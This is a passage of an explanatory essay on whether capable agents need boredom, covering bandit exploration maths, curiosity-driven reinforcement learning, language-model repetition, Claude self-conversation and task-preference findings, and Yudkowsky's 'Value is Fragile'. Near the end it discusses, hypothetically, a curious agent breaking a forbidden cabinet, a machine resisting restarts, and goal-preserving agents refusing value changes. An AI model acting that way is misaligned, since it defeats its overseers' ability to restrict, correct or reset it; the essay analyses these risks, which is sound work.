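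They compared this with an agent that settles for the first lever close enough to the maximum. Both agents value later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. If each pull counts 99% as much as the one before, the restless agent falls 50 points short of a perfect total, and the agent that settles falls at most 10 short. At 99.99%, the shortfalls are 5,000 and at most 100. So the more an agent values future rewards, the more it loses by never settling.

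Whether an agent keeps exploring can also depend on its exact goal. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) studied agents that aimed to keep their rewards above some threshold instead of maximizing them. They found that an agent would explore continually under one version of this goal but only a finite number of times under another.

### Whether this is boredom after all

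Tim Tyler, a commenter on LessWrong, thought Yudkowsky had shown only that optimizers get bored efficiently. He called boredom a universal instrumental value, meaning that agents with almost any goal will find it useful. Getting stuck is a common fault in goal-seeking programs, and any agent that does science or builds spaceships will have to avoid it. In his view, the paperclip maker repeats itself only because Yudkowsky assumed it had searched all its options.

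Tyler wanted to add boredom to the drives that Omohundro (2008) described in *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do certain things, such as improve themselves, unless someone explicitly prevents it. He calls these tendencies drives, but they need not involve feelings.

The lever agent doesn't fit his account of why optimizers stop exploring. Given a million levers and 10,000 pulls, it settles on one lever after about 140 trials and leaves more than 99.9% of the levers untouched. It stops because it has found a lever so good that searching for a better one would lower its expected total reward, not because it has exhausted the search space.

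Tyler could reply that the agent has at least found everything worth finding. It does so quickly because no lever can pay more than 1. Suppose instead that payoffs have no limit and that trying four times as many levers doubles the best payoff on average. The total payoff is then roughly proportional to (*T* − *m*) × √*m*, which is greatest when *m* is a third of *T*. Even with a trillion pulls, the agent should spend a third of them exploring, though it would still repeat one lever for the rest.

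The balance between exploring and repeating depends partly on how much there is to discover. Paperclip making seems to have a limit, because a kilogram of matter can't yield more than a kilogram of paperclips. Tyler also expected some of the necessary experiments to be enormous. An optimizer learning how to expand across a galaxy might have to explore for a very long time. If so, someone who watched the paperclip maker for its first million years might see nothing repetitive.

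Yudkowsky answered that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation doesn't produce anything like human boredom. An ideal agent would have a way to decide when to explore, but it would lose interest in new things as soon as they stopped being useful. Tyler thought it made no difference whether an agent felt bored or only behaved that way. If Tyler meant functional boredom, he was right that competent agents need it, and Yudkowsky had no reason to deny it.

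Tyler said a gold-mining machine would get bored with unprofitable research but never with digging holes. Likewise, the paperclip maker can tire of research but not of making paperclips. Tyler thought people were similarly protected from getting bored with food and sex. But another commenter pointed out that people do get tired of eating the same food, even when it is as nourishing as ever.

Not getting bored can also help. One participant in the discussion mentioned a professional poker player who has to keep using the best known strategy through a year-long losing streak. A player who got fed up and tried something new would probably lose even more.

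A more radical objection is that pursuing a fixed goal is a bad way to achieve anything difficult. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov asks whether agents with stable goals would lose out to agents that just looked for novelty. He draws on work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who argue that search programs can do better by looking for new behaviours than by trying to get closer to an objective. In a maze, for example, a program that always moves closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end, because the only route to the exit first leads away from it.

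The reply to Vendrov was that such programs can't plan far ahead. An agent that could plan would leave the dead end because it expected to learn something useful elsewhere. It would seek novelty as a means to its goal, as the cheesecake eater does in its first million years, and stop when novelty no longer helped.

### Flying searches and unsolvable problems

Another critic of *Value is Fragile* argued that boredom approximates the best way of searching, so a superintelligence would have a better form of it. The critic's evidence was that fruit flies and the coast guard both search by Lévy flights, which mix many short moves with a few long ones. The short moves cover one area thoroughly, and the long ones keep the searcher from spending too much time there.

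Such a path can be a good way to look for scattered targets when there is no clue to where they are. But a searcher also needs to know when to stop. Once the coast guard has found a missing boat, its job is to bring the boat home, and a crew that kept flying around the sea because it had grown used to variety would be failing at that job.

The critic also argued that a perfect paperclip maker would never run out of interesting mathematics if any undecidable problems mattered for making paperclips. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure solves every case. One example is telling whether a program will ever stop.

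But the machine would work on a problem only if it expected the answer to gain it more paperclips than it would lose by doing the work. One respondent pointed out that a problem can be unsolvable in general even if its hard cases never come up in practice. If one did come up, the machine might find a way around it. Engineers build reliable software without a general method for telling whether programs stop, partly by writing programs that are easy to check. A machine that controlled its factories could design them so that the hard cases rarely arose.

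According to the same reply, perfect play tends to be less varied than ordinary play. Players start with few coherent strategies and learn many as they improve. As they approach perfection, they find most of these strategies inferior and drop them. By checking every possibility, computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces left, and the winning moves often look arbitrary even to experts.

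Video games are a more extreme case. *Elden Ring* is designed to take even a very good player hours, but people found a way to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and using a glitch that throws the character across the game world. Finding such a trick can be fascinating, but afterwards the fastest player just does the same thing each time.

The critic agreed that a paperclip maker would be much less interesting if it could find a trick like that for the whole universe, but doubted that one existed. Perfect play might also stay interesting in richer games, such as a contest to solve the Busy Beaver problem. Nobody knows whether making paperclips is more like that contest or more like *Elden Ring*. If it is more like the contest, a maximizer would spend much more of its time on research, but only while the research led to more paperclips than it could have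 made by using the same resources directly.

### When payoffs change

The lever agent settles permanently because nothing it has learned goes out of date. Suppose that after each pull there is a one in a hundred chance that every lever gets a new payoff. The agent can tell when this has happened, because its usual lever pays a different amount.

The next change is always about a hundred pulls away on average, however long the optimizer has been playing. It should therefore always settle for a lever that pays at least 0.91, as if it had a hundred pulls left. It makes ten trials on average after each change, so it keeps spending a tenth of its time exploring forever. If changes come once in 10,000 pulls on average, it makes about a hundred trials after each one and spends 1% of its time exploring.

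This agent never gets stuck on one lever. It doesn't get bored either, since it would pull the same lever a million times if nothing changed. Agrawal and colleagues' simulated agent had a harder problem, because it got no signal when the other option changed.

But an agent that keeps exploring doesn't necessarily keep gaining insight. Each time the payoffs change, its knowledge of the old ones becomes useless, and it repeats the same routine of trying levers and settling on one, much as Rawls's grass counter moves on to a new lawn. By Yudkowsky's standard, its life is as repetitive as the grass counter's. Once it had found a good lever, a capable agent might also prefer to stop the changes if it could do so easily, and then it would settle on that lever for good.

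Exploring is pointless if rewards change too fast. When every lever gets a new reward after every pull, nothing the agent learns on one pull helps it on the next. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern similarly argues that an agent benefits from curiosity only if its environment is unpredictable enough to be worth learning about but stable enough for the lessons to last. The agent also needs a memory, some way to use what it learns, and enough time for the learning to be worthwhile. If any of these is missing, training will not produce curious behaviour.

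Gwern also thinks an observer could easily misread an agent that had learned to explore perfectly. The agent might look curious while placing no value on information for its own sake. The observer would find out only when the agent ignored something interesting but useless.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents on rewards alone, with no bonus for exploring. In one task, an agent chose repeatedly among three levers, each of which paid out with a fixed probability. After each round, the probabilities might change. The researchers scored the agents on a scale where 0 means doing as well as random choice and 1 means doing as well as an agent that always knows the best lever.

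When the probabilities lasted 30 rounds on average, the agent scored 0.70, better than two standard methods that have exploration built in. At ten rounds it scored 0.51, and at three it scored 0.33. When the probabilities changed after every round, it scored 0.04, indistinguishable from chance. An agent that could remember only a very short stretch of its past also did no better than chance.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to explore from rewards alone, but weaker evidence that exploration disappears when the environment keeps changing, because Rentschler and Roberts judged exploration mainly by how much reward the agents earned. If the levers change after every round, no strategy can beat chance, so an agent that explored constantly would get the same score as one that didn't explore at all.

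They also trained one agent to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it wasn't rewarded for gathering information to use later. To their surprise, it still tried different levers at first and gradually settled on one. They think its early estimates depended so erratically on the details of what it had just seen that its choices were effectively random, and that the estimates became steadier as it gathered more evidence. In a harder task, crossing a grid with holes in it, training agents to maximize only the current attempt's reward lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

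An agent can therefore look curious without valuing information even as a means to an end. Its estimates may just be unsteady. So we should be cautious about inferring boredom or curiosity from how a machine explores, as we had to be with mink.

### When repetition has a price

*Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a short answer in the same online supplement, says that a machine wouldn't have boredom by default, and that if it did, different things would bore it than bore us. It responds to the common objection that a machine whose goal was to make tiny titanium cubes would surely get bored with them. One can still give the lever agent a dislike of repetition, though, and see what happens.

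If payoffs are fixed again, but the agent loses 0.1 points whenever it pulls a lever it has pulled before, then with 100 pulls it does best to try about 15 levers instead of 13 and then repeat the best one. Raising the penalty to 0.4 only increases the number of levers it tries to about 31. The agent still ends up fixated on one lever, because the penalty is smaller than the payoff it would lose on average by switching to untried ones. Once the penalty reaches 0.5, even a perfect lever is worth no more the second time than an untried one, so the agent has no reason to repeat anything.

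People usually get more bored the longer they do the same thing. Suppose a lever pays 0.01 points less each time the agent pulls it. A lever that first paid 0.95 will pay 0.5 after 45 pulls, and the agent will do as well to try a new one. If the levers never recover, the agent will keep moving to new ones until none are left. If they recover while it leaves them alone, it may find enough good ones to rotate among them forever.

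An agent that rotates among activities has variety, but it has stopped learning. Yudkowsky's mid-level novelty would instead require a penalty for activities that no longer teach the agent anything. So a dislike of repetition doesn't guarantee that a mind will keep discovering things, or even that it will avoid fixation. Both depend on how strong the dislike is and on what counts as a repetition.

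A mind that began without such a dislike would have no reason to adopt one. Yudkowsky and Soares use the cube maker to argue this. It might correctly predict that if it gave itself a new goal, such as happiness, it would be glad afterwards and never want to change back. But it chooses whatever it expects to produce the most cubes, and it expects fewer if it changes its goal. They compare this to offering a person a pill that would make them care only about titanium cubes. Most of us would refuse the pill, even though we would be grateful after taking it.

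The lever agent expects about 87 points from 100 pulls without a penalty, but about 50 with a penalty of 0.5, because it would then pull a new lever every time. It evaluates the change by its current goal of collecting points, so it rejects the penalty.

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose an agent already has the penalty of 0.5, and someone offers to remove it. If the agent refuses, it can expect 50 points. If it accepts, its future self will try 13 levers and then repeat one of them 87 times. The present agent would subtract half a point for each repeat, which leaves about 44, so it would rather keep its dislike of repetition.

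Yudkowsky and Soares also say that even a machine that started with a drive to be curious might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if the machine is curious only because curiosity helps it get something else, such as cubes. But if it values discovery for its own sake, by their own argument it should protect that value as firmly as the cube maker protects its cubes. They do allow that some machines may prefer to keep an emotional way of investigating things, and that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people have.

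### Innate boredom and learned strategies

The calculations above were easy because the agent knew what range of payoffs to expect and learned a lever's exact payoff by pulling it once. Real decisions are rarely that simple. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, start from the common view that animals can't calculate the right balance between exploring and exploiting, because the problem is mathematically intractable. They propose that animals can avoid this problem by valuing curiosity in its own right.

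This gives a better reason to expect boredom in able minds than the worry about getting stuck. A mind with limited time to think needs shortcuts, and a dislike of monotony may be a good one. But other shortcuts might also work, such as setting a time limit for each task or making a random choice now and then. The mind could also treat a dislike of monotony as a rule of thumb and ignore it when it had reason to think it was wrong, as a poker player can ignore the urge to try something new.

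The neuroscientist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes discussed this with another LessWrong user, who thought boredom was a poor example of a human value because people want to avoid it mainly for the sake of other things. Getting bored leads them to explore, which helps them earn money, impress others and make friends. The user wasn't worried that a humanlike AI that never got bored would take over, because it would be bad at anything open-ended.

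Byrnes thought this confused the reason boredom evolved with the reason people find it unpleasant. People are born afraid of heights because falling killed many animals before they could reproduce. But someone looking over a cliff feels afraid without working out that falling would interfere with their plans, and would feel afraid even if they had grown up somewhere with no dangerous drops. In the same way, he thinks, boredom is unpleasant in itself, whatever purpose it served in evolution.

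The other user replied that people learn part of what they fear. Mountaineers have to learn which heights are dangerous, and toddlers fall down stairs. The user thought curiosity was probably also part innate and part learned. Byrnes agreed, so the disagreement was partly about how much is learned. If he is right that boredom is innately unpleasant, people would dislike monotony even when they had nothing to gain from leaving it. Geana and colleagues found something similar. People in their study got more bored with a game when a better task awaited them, even though they couldn't leave early.

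Byrnes also disagreed about the AI. If he wanted to make a humanlike AI as capable as possible, he would give it innate boredom during its "childhood" and let the boredom gradually fade to nothing. By then, the machine would have learned better ways to decide when to move on. The other user accepted that instincts such as curiosity are most useful early in life.

Children do seem more curious than adults, which fits Byrnes's proposal, but we would also expect this if people never learned better strategies. The lever agent, for example, explores less as it runs out of time, even though its rule never changes. Supporting Byrnes would require finding people who had become less prone to boredom but better at leaving activities that were no longer worthwhile.

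A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* granted that a superintelligence might be able to plan its exploration without any drive to explore, but asked how it would become superintelligent without one. A young mind that can't yet judge what is worth learning could use curiosity to practise and improve, so the commenter expected powerful AI to have something like curiosity unless its makers worked hard to leave it out.

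The success of Rentschler and Roberts' agents isn't evidence against this objection, because the agents never had to decide what to try while they were learning. They learned from records of random choices that the researchers had generated. Their success shows that a learner doesn't need a drive to explore if someone else supplies the experience.

For machines, that may be enough. Gwern points out that each kitten has to learn to hunt from the beginning, through play, because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull. A robotic cat could start with everything earlier robots had learned and need only a few seconds to get used to its new body. Machines can also learn from the enormous record of what people have already tried, including their mistakes.

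Gwern goes further and suggests that a large group of robots could explore well even if no robot ever changed its theory. Each robot would be as stubborn as the most persistent of Fabre's wasps, acting on one theory about the world until it succeeded or was destroyed. The designers would then use the results to update the robots' shared model and send out new robots with better theories, so the group as a whole would give up on failing ideas.

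## Artificial agents built with and without boredom

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began designing machines with a kind of boredom around 1990. At the time, programs that learned about their surroundings often acted at random and wasted much of their time on things they had already learned. Schmidhuber wanted a program that could detect for itself when to move on, whereas Gwern's stubborn robots would rely on their designers to abandon failing ideas.

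*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes two designs. In both, a controller chooses actions and a separate "world model" predicts what the controller will observe next. The older design rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong, so the controller sought out situations that the model predicted poorly. As the model learned about a situation, its errors and the controller's reward shrank, and the controller turned to something else. Schmidhuber wrote that the controller got "bored", though the only change was that one kind of action no longer produced a reward.

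This works only if the model can eventually correct its errors. Where the environment is random, the model will go on making mistakes however long it trains, and the controller will go on collecting rewards for them. Schmidhuber's newer design therefore rewards improvement. An extra module estimates how wrong the model's prediction is likely to be in each situation, and the program updates this estimate after every observation. The reward is then

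expected error before learning − expected error after learning,

plus whatever the agent earns from any outside task. A situation it has mastered pays nothing, because there is no error left to remove. A random situation pays nothing either, because the error never falls.

Suppose an agent can look at a clock it already predicts perfectly, a toy, a puzzle, or a television showing random static. Its prediction error for the toy starts at 8 and halves with each look. Its error for the puzzle starts at 6 and falls by 1.5 with each look. Its error for the television is always 5.

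| | Clock | Toy | Puzzle | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for error, look by look | 0, 0, 0 … | 8, 4, 2 … | 6, 4.5, 3 … | 5, 5, 5 … |
| Reward for improvement, look by look | 0, 0, 0 … | 4, 2, 1 … | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 … | 0, 0, 0 … |

If the agent is rewarded for error, it looks once at the toy and once at the puzzle. A second look would earn it 4 from the toy or 4.5 from the puzzle, so it turns to the television and stays there forever. If it is rewarded for improvement, it looks at the toy twice, then switches to the puzzle, solves it in four looks, and goes back to finish the toy. This assumes the agent can already predict how much it will learn from each look. Schmidhuber's program had to learn that by trial and error.

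The agent can get at most 8 points in total for improving its model of the toy, because the model had only 8 points of error to remove. It can't get more by forgetting the toy and learning it again, because the rule deducts points whenever the model gets worse.

Schmidhuber tested the design in a simulated world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably and some at random. The model's errors on the predictable states fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Random exploration is a weak baseline, but the program did learn to avoid the unpredictable states.

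Once this agent has learned everything it can, every choice gives it zero reward. It then has no reason to prefer one choice to another, which makes it more apathetic than bored.

### A television that always shows something new

Researchers call the weakness of the older design the noisy-television problem. An agent that seeks surprise becomes fixated on television static, because no amount of watching makes it easier to predict. A dislike of repetition wouldn't help, because static never repeats. The agent needs to lose interest in things it can't learn from, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of what boredom should do.

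An agent can still learn a lot from surprise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents earned rewards only for failing to predict what would happen next. They got no points for playing well and no signal when a game ended. Even so, they scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the screen. With more computing power, an agent in *Super Mario Bros.* discovered eleven levels.

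The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers make games that keep showing good players new things. It doesn't work in every game, and in a few the agents did worse than random play.

In another test, the researchers put a reward in the last of nine rooms in a maze. Agents trained with only this reward never found it, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents also rewarded for surprise usually learned to reach the goal every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and let the agents change the channel at random, learning became drastically slower, although some agents still reached the goal if the experiment ran for long enough.

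The agents without curiosity support the functional version of the competence claim, since an agent that is new to a task and rarely rewarded does badly if nothing drives it to explore. The television example shows that a badly chosen incentive to explore can cause the fixation that boredom is supposed to prevent.

One proposed solution was to ignore anything the agent can't affect. This helps if the television changes by itself, but it fails when the agent has the remote control, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Another solution is to count how often the agent has been in each state and reward it for visiting rare ones. This works in small grid worlds but is impractical when there are too many states to count.

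Later methods did not fully solve this problem either. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested agents that carried a television with them through a maze and could watch it at any time. One popular method, which was supposed to have solved the problem, still gave its highest rewards for watching. The researchers' version, which rewarded unfamiliar kinds of surprise, was also drawn mainly to the television, though less strongly. It was the only curious agent to do better than an agent with no curiosity, and the improvement was small, from 0.85 to 0.9.

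Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. They used one neural network to predict the next observation and another to estimate how wrong the first had been before its latest round of training. In one test, the same picture always came after a handwritten 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 came after a 1. The rewards in both cases fell to about zero within 150 training steps. An older method took about 400 steps and gave higher rewards for the random digits in the meantime, and another never stopped rewarding them.

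Hou and colleagues' most informative experiment used a simulated car on a hill and measured how many combinations of position and speed each agent tried. An extra action replaced what the agent observed with random numbers. Without this action, their agent covered 76.5% of the combinations and the best rival covered 91.2%. With it, their agent covered 67.0% and the best rival 61.0%. An agent that tried to ignore whatever it couldn't affect fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. There were only five runs of each, and results varied a lot between runs, but rewarding improvement seems to protect an agent from noise, while making it explore less than its rivals when there is no noise.

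The measure of improvement also affects when an agent loses interest. Hou and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, on which halving an error earns the same reward whether the error was large or small. On that scale, the agent in the earlier example would earn the same reward each time it looked at the toy, and would lose interest only when its error stopped halving.

A learner that chooses what to do by its own progress may also give up too soon. Someone trying to prove a theorem might make no measurable progress for months before finding the key idea. An agent that estimated its future progress from its recent progress would probably have switched to something it was improving at. So although this kind of functional boredom is good at getting an agent away from static, it is less useful for helping the agent distinguish static from a hard problem.

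### Language models that repeat themselves

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text. They write by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, and nothing in that basic procedure checks whether the text is still making progress.

Language models can get stuck repeating themselves. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model which always chose the most likely continuation often ended up repeating the same phrase. Each repetition made the next one more likely, because the model had learned to continue patterns, and text that has repeated a phrase several times is likely to repeat it again.

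Developers usually avoid this by having the program choose at random among the likely words. Some developers also make a word less likely each time the model uses it. This penalty is a very crude form of functional boredom. Like Peer's timer, it applies whether or not the activity is still useful. It discourages pointless sentences, but also variable names that a programmer needs on every line.

A model can also lack variety across conversations. Developers adjust chatbots after their basic training to give answers that people rate highly, and Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that this made the answers less varied. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write a metaphor about time 50 times. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving.

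A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others, much like Henry Molaison with his magazines, so returning to rivers in separate conversations doesn't show that it never tires of them. Testing whether it would tire of an answer requires letting it see what it has already said.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published such a test in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other after giving them an open-ended instruction, such as telling them they had complete freedom. Anthropic analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

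In at least nine conversations out of ten, the two copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity or something similar, and many had dwindled to emojis, Sanskrit words or empty space. The word "consciousness" appeared 96 times in the average conversation, and a spiral emoji appeared 2,725 times in one of them. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points. It says it did not train the model to do this.

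In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer describes the copies of Claude as converging in a kind of feedback loop. This explanation is plausible. If each copy answers warmth with slightly more warmth, thirty turns are enough to turn a polite greeting into ecstasy. A human partner would usually change the subject, but each copy's only partner had the same habits.

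When the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the emojis and the silence. In the longer conversations, the copies may therefore have finished talking but had no way to leave. So they could recognise that a conversation was over, but when they couldn't end it, they generally didn't start a new topic, though they could have.

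The same state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or a role to play. In those cases, the model drifted away from its task towards something else, rather than getting stuck on the task.

The tendency may depend on details of training. *Section 5*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists less spiritual behaviour among the changes from earlier models.

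None of this shows that the copies were happy. When researchers showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the conversations as positive and joyous, assuming it had experiences at all. But it was interpreting text that other copies had written, as any reader might. Anthropic says that its models learned to be helpful to users rather than to report their inner states accurately. A person who wrote the same emoji two thousand times would probably be either ecstatic or very bored, but we can't assume either of a language model.

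### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave models more opportunity to find something to do. He tested GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI. Each had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider told each model that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, and it ended every cycle with a note to itself, which it read at the start of the next.

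No model stayed idle, and in seven of the 18 runs the model chose a project and worked on it methodically. One run of o3 began with the behaviour of ants and proposed a search method in which simulated ants leave a chemical warning on bad routes. It then worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program to test the idea, and checked the program for mistakes by reasoning through it, because it could not run it.

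In another four runs, the models experimented on themselves. In one of these, Gemini predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. It read its own notes instead, decided this result was fascinating, and planned a better experiment. In the remaining seven runs, the models philosophised about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time.

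These results count against a simple version of the fixation claim. As far as anyone knows, the models have no unpleasant feeling that makes them move on, yet they moved on without repeating themselves much. Szeider had set up a warning to appear when a model's latest reflections were very similar to earlier ones, with the response left up to the model, but the warning rarely appeared.

But the instructions also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. A model that follows instructions well would explore even if it had no tendency to do so on its own. Ten cycles is also a short time, and the operator sometimes helped. In one run, Opus 4.1 linked its own existence to a famous theorem in logic. The operator questioned the link, and the model turned to scientific theories of consciousness. The two copies of Opus 4 had nobody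 to question their claims in this way.

Szeider also asked the models to rate their own experience on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). After the tenth cycle, he replaced the model in each run with each of the others in turn, so that each replacement judged another model's record as if it were its own past. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own records an average of 1, while Gemini and Sonnet gave theirs 8.3. But when Grok inherited Sonnet's records, its average rating rose to 9.3.

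A model's report about its experience therefore depends heavily on which model it is and the text it has just processed. We would have to allow for the same influences in any report or denial of boredom from one of these models.

### Preferences about dull work

To study what Claude Opus 4 prefers, Anthropic researchers gave it pairs of tasks, told it to do whichever it preferred, and ranked the tasks by how often it chose them. The options included doing nothing, which ranked above 87% of harmful tasks but only about 8% of beneficial ones. The model slightly preferred easy tasks to hard ones, preferred having a free choice, and showed no consistent preference about the subject.

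Anthropic also measured Claude Mythos Preview's task preferences in 2026, using 3,600 tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, from the same set of notes on the model's system card, Mythos Preview's choices were more strongly linked to task difficulty than those of any other model compared. It was also the first to show a statistically reliable preference for tasks that involved more independent exploration.

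The result doesn't establish that the newer model would dislike repetitive work. Hard work can be monotonous, such as translating a thousand difficult contracts, and easy work can be varied, such as solving a thousand different riddles. To measure a preference about repetition, researchers would have to keep the difficulty the same and vary how many times the model had already done the task. If the model were less inclined to choose the fortieth invoice than the first, but no less inclined to choose an equally easy new task, it would at least be choosing as a bored clerk does.

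Models have expressed a dislike of repetition. Before Anthropic released Opus 4, the research organisation Eleos AI interviewed it about its welfare. The model speculated that if it could be harmed, the causes would probably include repetitive, low-value tasks, harmful requests, pressure to be dishonest and failing to help people. But models learn from human writing, in which people often complain about dull jobs, so a model could learn to make the same complaint without having anything resembling boredom.

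Anthropic also searched 250,000 early conversations with users for signs of distress, and found them in 0.55%. Persistent, repeated requests seemed to turn ordinary refusals into expressions of distress. The requests were mostly for harmful or graphic content, so this is weak evidence that the model dislikes repetition itself. It might have reacted quite differently to repeated requests for something harmless, such as a cake recipe.

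A model's denials of boredom are no more reliable than its complaints. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have learned to give approved answers about itself. In *Claude Opus 5*, he reports that the later model first gave a 41% chance that it mattered morally for its own sake, then lowered its estimate to between 15% and 35% after researchers let it read a draft of its system card and other internal documents. A model's statement that it is perfectly happy to check invoices all day may likewise mainly reflect its training.

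### A bored machine looking for something to do

In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, Elpidorou argues that machines that learn independently will need boredom. Without it, they might be endlessly amused by one thing, learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle. But he thinks we should worry about what bored machines might do, since bored people have started forest fires, stolen a tank and committed murder. An advanced machine's need for engagement could also grow much faster than its opportunities to satisfy it. He concludes that people might have to keep a superintelligent machine entertained as well as confined.

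He thinks boredom is a function, so any machine with that function has boredom, though he doesn't claim that future machines are certain to be bored. This argument supports only functional boredom, whereas the people who do terrible things when bored also feel bored.

The feeling of boredom probably matters in the human cases, including that of the people who gave themselves electric shocks. Schmidhuber's agent doesn't suffer when it runs out of things to learn, so it has nothing to escape from and could stay in front of the clock indefinitely.

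Still, Elpidorou's warning applies even to an agent that feels no discomfort. Suppose an agent has learned all it can from the toy and the puzzle, and breaking open a locked cabinet would teach it something new. The clock gives no reward, so the cabinet is now the best option. Burda and colleagues' agents had already developed something like an instinct for survival, because dying returned them to the dull start of the game. That is harmless in a game, but a machine might resist being restarted for the same reason.

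There is little evidence so far that language models behave like this. None of Szeider's agents asked for more abilities or complained about its limits. But they had only ten cycles, plenty to write about, and no tools except a memory and a way to send messages. A proper test of the warning would leave an agent for a long time with nothing interesting to do and a forbidden way to make things more interesting, much like the situation of the people in the room with the Lego puzzle.

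Designers can limit the danger by giving curiosity less weight. If learning about the cabinet earns the agent 4 points and the designers deduct 3 for the damage, the agent will break it. If they halve the weight of curiosity, the agent earns only 2 points for learning and will leave the cabinet alone. When Burda and colleagues combined curiosity with game scores, they gave curiosity a hundredth of the weight. Letting innate boredom fade as a machine matures, as Byrnes suggests, would have a similar effect. But a low weight protects only the things that the designers remembered to penalize the agent for damaging. If they forgot about the cabinet, the agent loses no points for breaking it, and once it has nothing else to learn, even a hundredth of 4 points is enough to make it do so.

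## A mind that replays one best moment

Schmidhuber's curious agent cared only about learning, whereas Yudkowsky's best-known mind without boredom has nearly all human values. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that lacks only the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It gains control of all the space it can ever reach, finds the single experience that scores highest by its remaining values, and replays it until the end of time.

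The experience need not be crude. Yudkowsky once described the result as whole civilizations of minds living through the most exciting thing ever, which we would be glad to see happen once. A reader pointed out that the mind would choose whatever best satisfied all its values together, which might not be the most exciting thing. For example, it might fill a billion galaxies with repetitions of the same hour, in which two old friends meet again after each had thought the other was dead.

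The argument has three premises:

1. If a mind has every human value except a desire for variety, the best future by its values is one experience repeated everywhere.
2. The mind is powerful enough, and pursues its values hard enough, to bring that future about.
3. That future is worth almost nothing.

Leaving out one human value can therefore make the future almost worthless. Yudkowsky claims this for several values, though not for every one. In another of his examples, a mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or found love, and doesn't care whether it really has.

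Critics disagree about which premise to reject. Hedonists, who think pleasure is the only thing good in itself, reject premise 3. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the principle behind premises 1 and 2, that a mind with slightly wrong values will ruin the future if it pursues them hard enough. Others suspect we dislike the replay only because a mind stuck in one moment couldn't respond to danger. If so, premise 1 may be false and we have less reason to believe premise 3.

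### Why one experience wins

Once the mind has found its best option, it has no reason to do anything else, much like the lever agent once it had settled. If the reunion were worth 100 points and an hour of wonderful music were worth 99.9 for the same energy, the mind would never play any music. If the two were exactly tied, it might mix them, but it would have no preference for doing so.

A mind without boredom would still repeat itself if, like people, it had many values and gained less from each additional hour spent on any one of them. Suppose that *x* hours of friendship are worth √*x* points to the mind, and that music works the same way. If it has 100 hours, it gets 10 points by spending them all on friendship and about 14 by dividing them equally, so it divides them. But it still has no reason to vary the friendship or the music, so it replays two experiences, the best hour of each,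 instead of one.

A more serious problem is that some of the mind's other values seem to require variety. If it wants to make real discoveries, it can't discover the same theorem twice unless it forgets the first time. If it wants real friendship, two people who exist only for the hour of their reunion won't satisfy it, because they never knew each other. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might shape the future, similarly argued that in a world filled with copies of one happy person, all her relationships would be fake because none of her friends would exist.

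The mind could solve this by repeating something longer. It could create both friends as children and let them grow up, along with everyone else in their town. But each round would then contain a lot of variety, which makes premise 3 harder to believe. If a billion planets each lived through the same thousand years of history, with real friendships and discoveries on every one, it isn't obvious that this would be worth almost nothing.

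Yudkowsky's argument works best for an experience that is short but still satisfies the mind's other values. Some experiences, such as listening to music, may not depend much on what came before. But if the best experience is an entire life or a civilization's history, a mind without boredom would still create much of what we want from the future.

### Small differences in values

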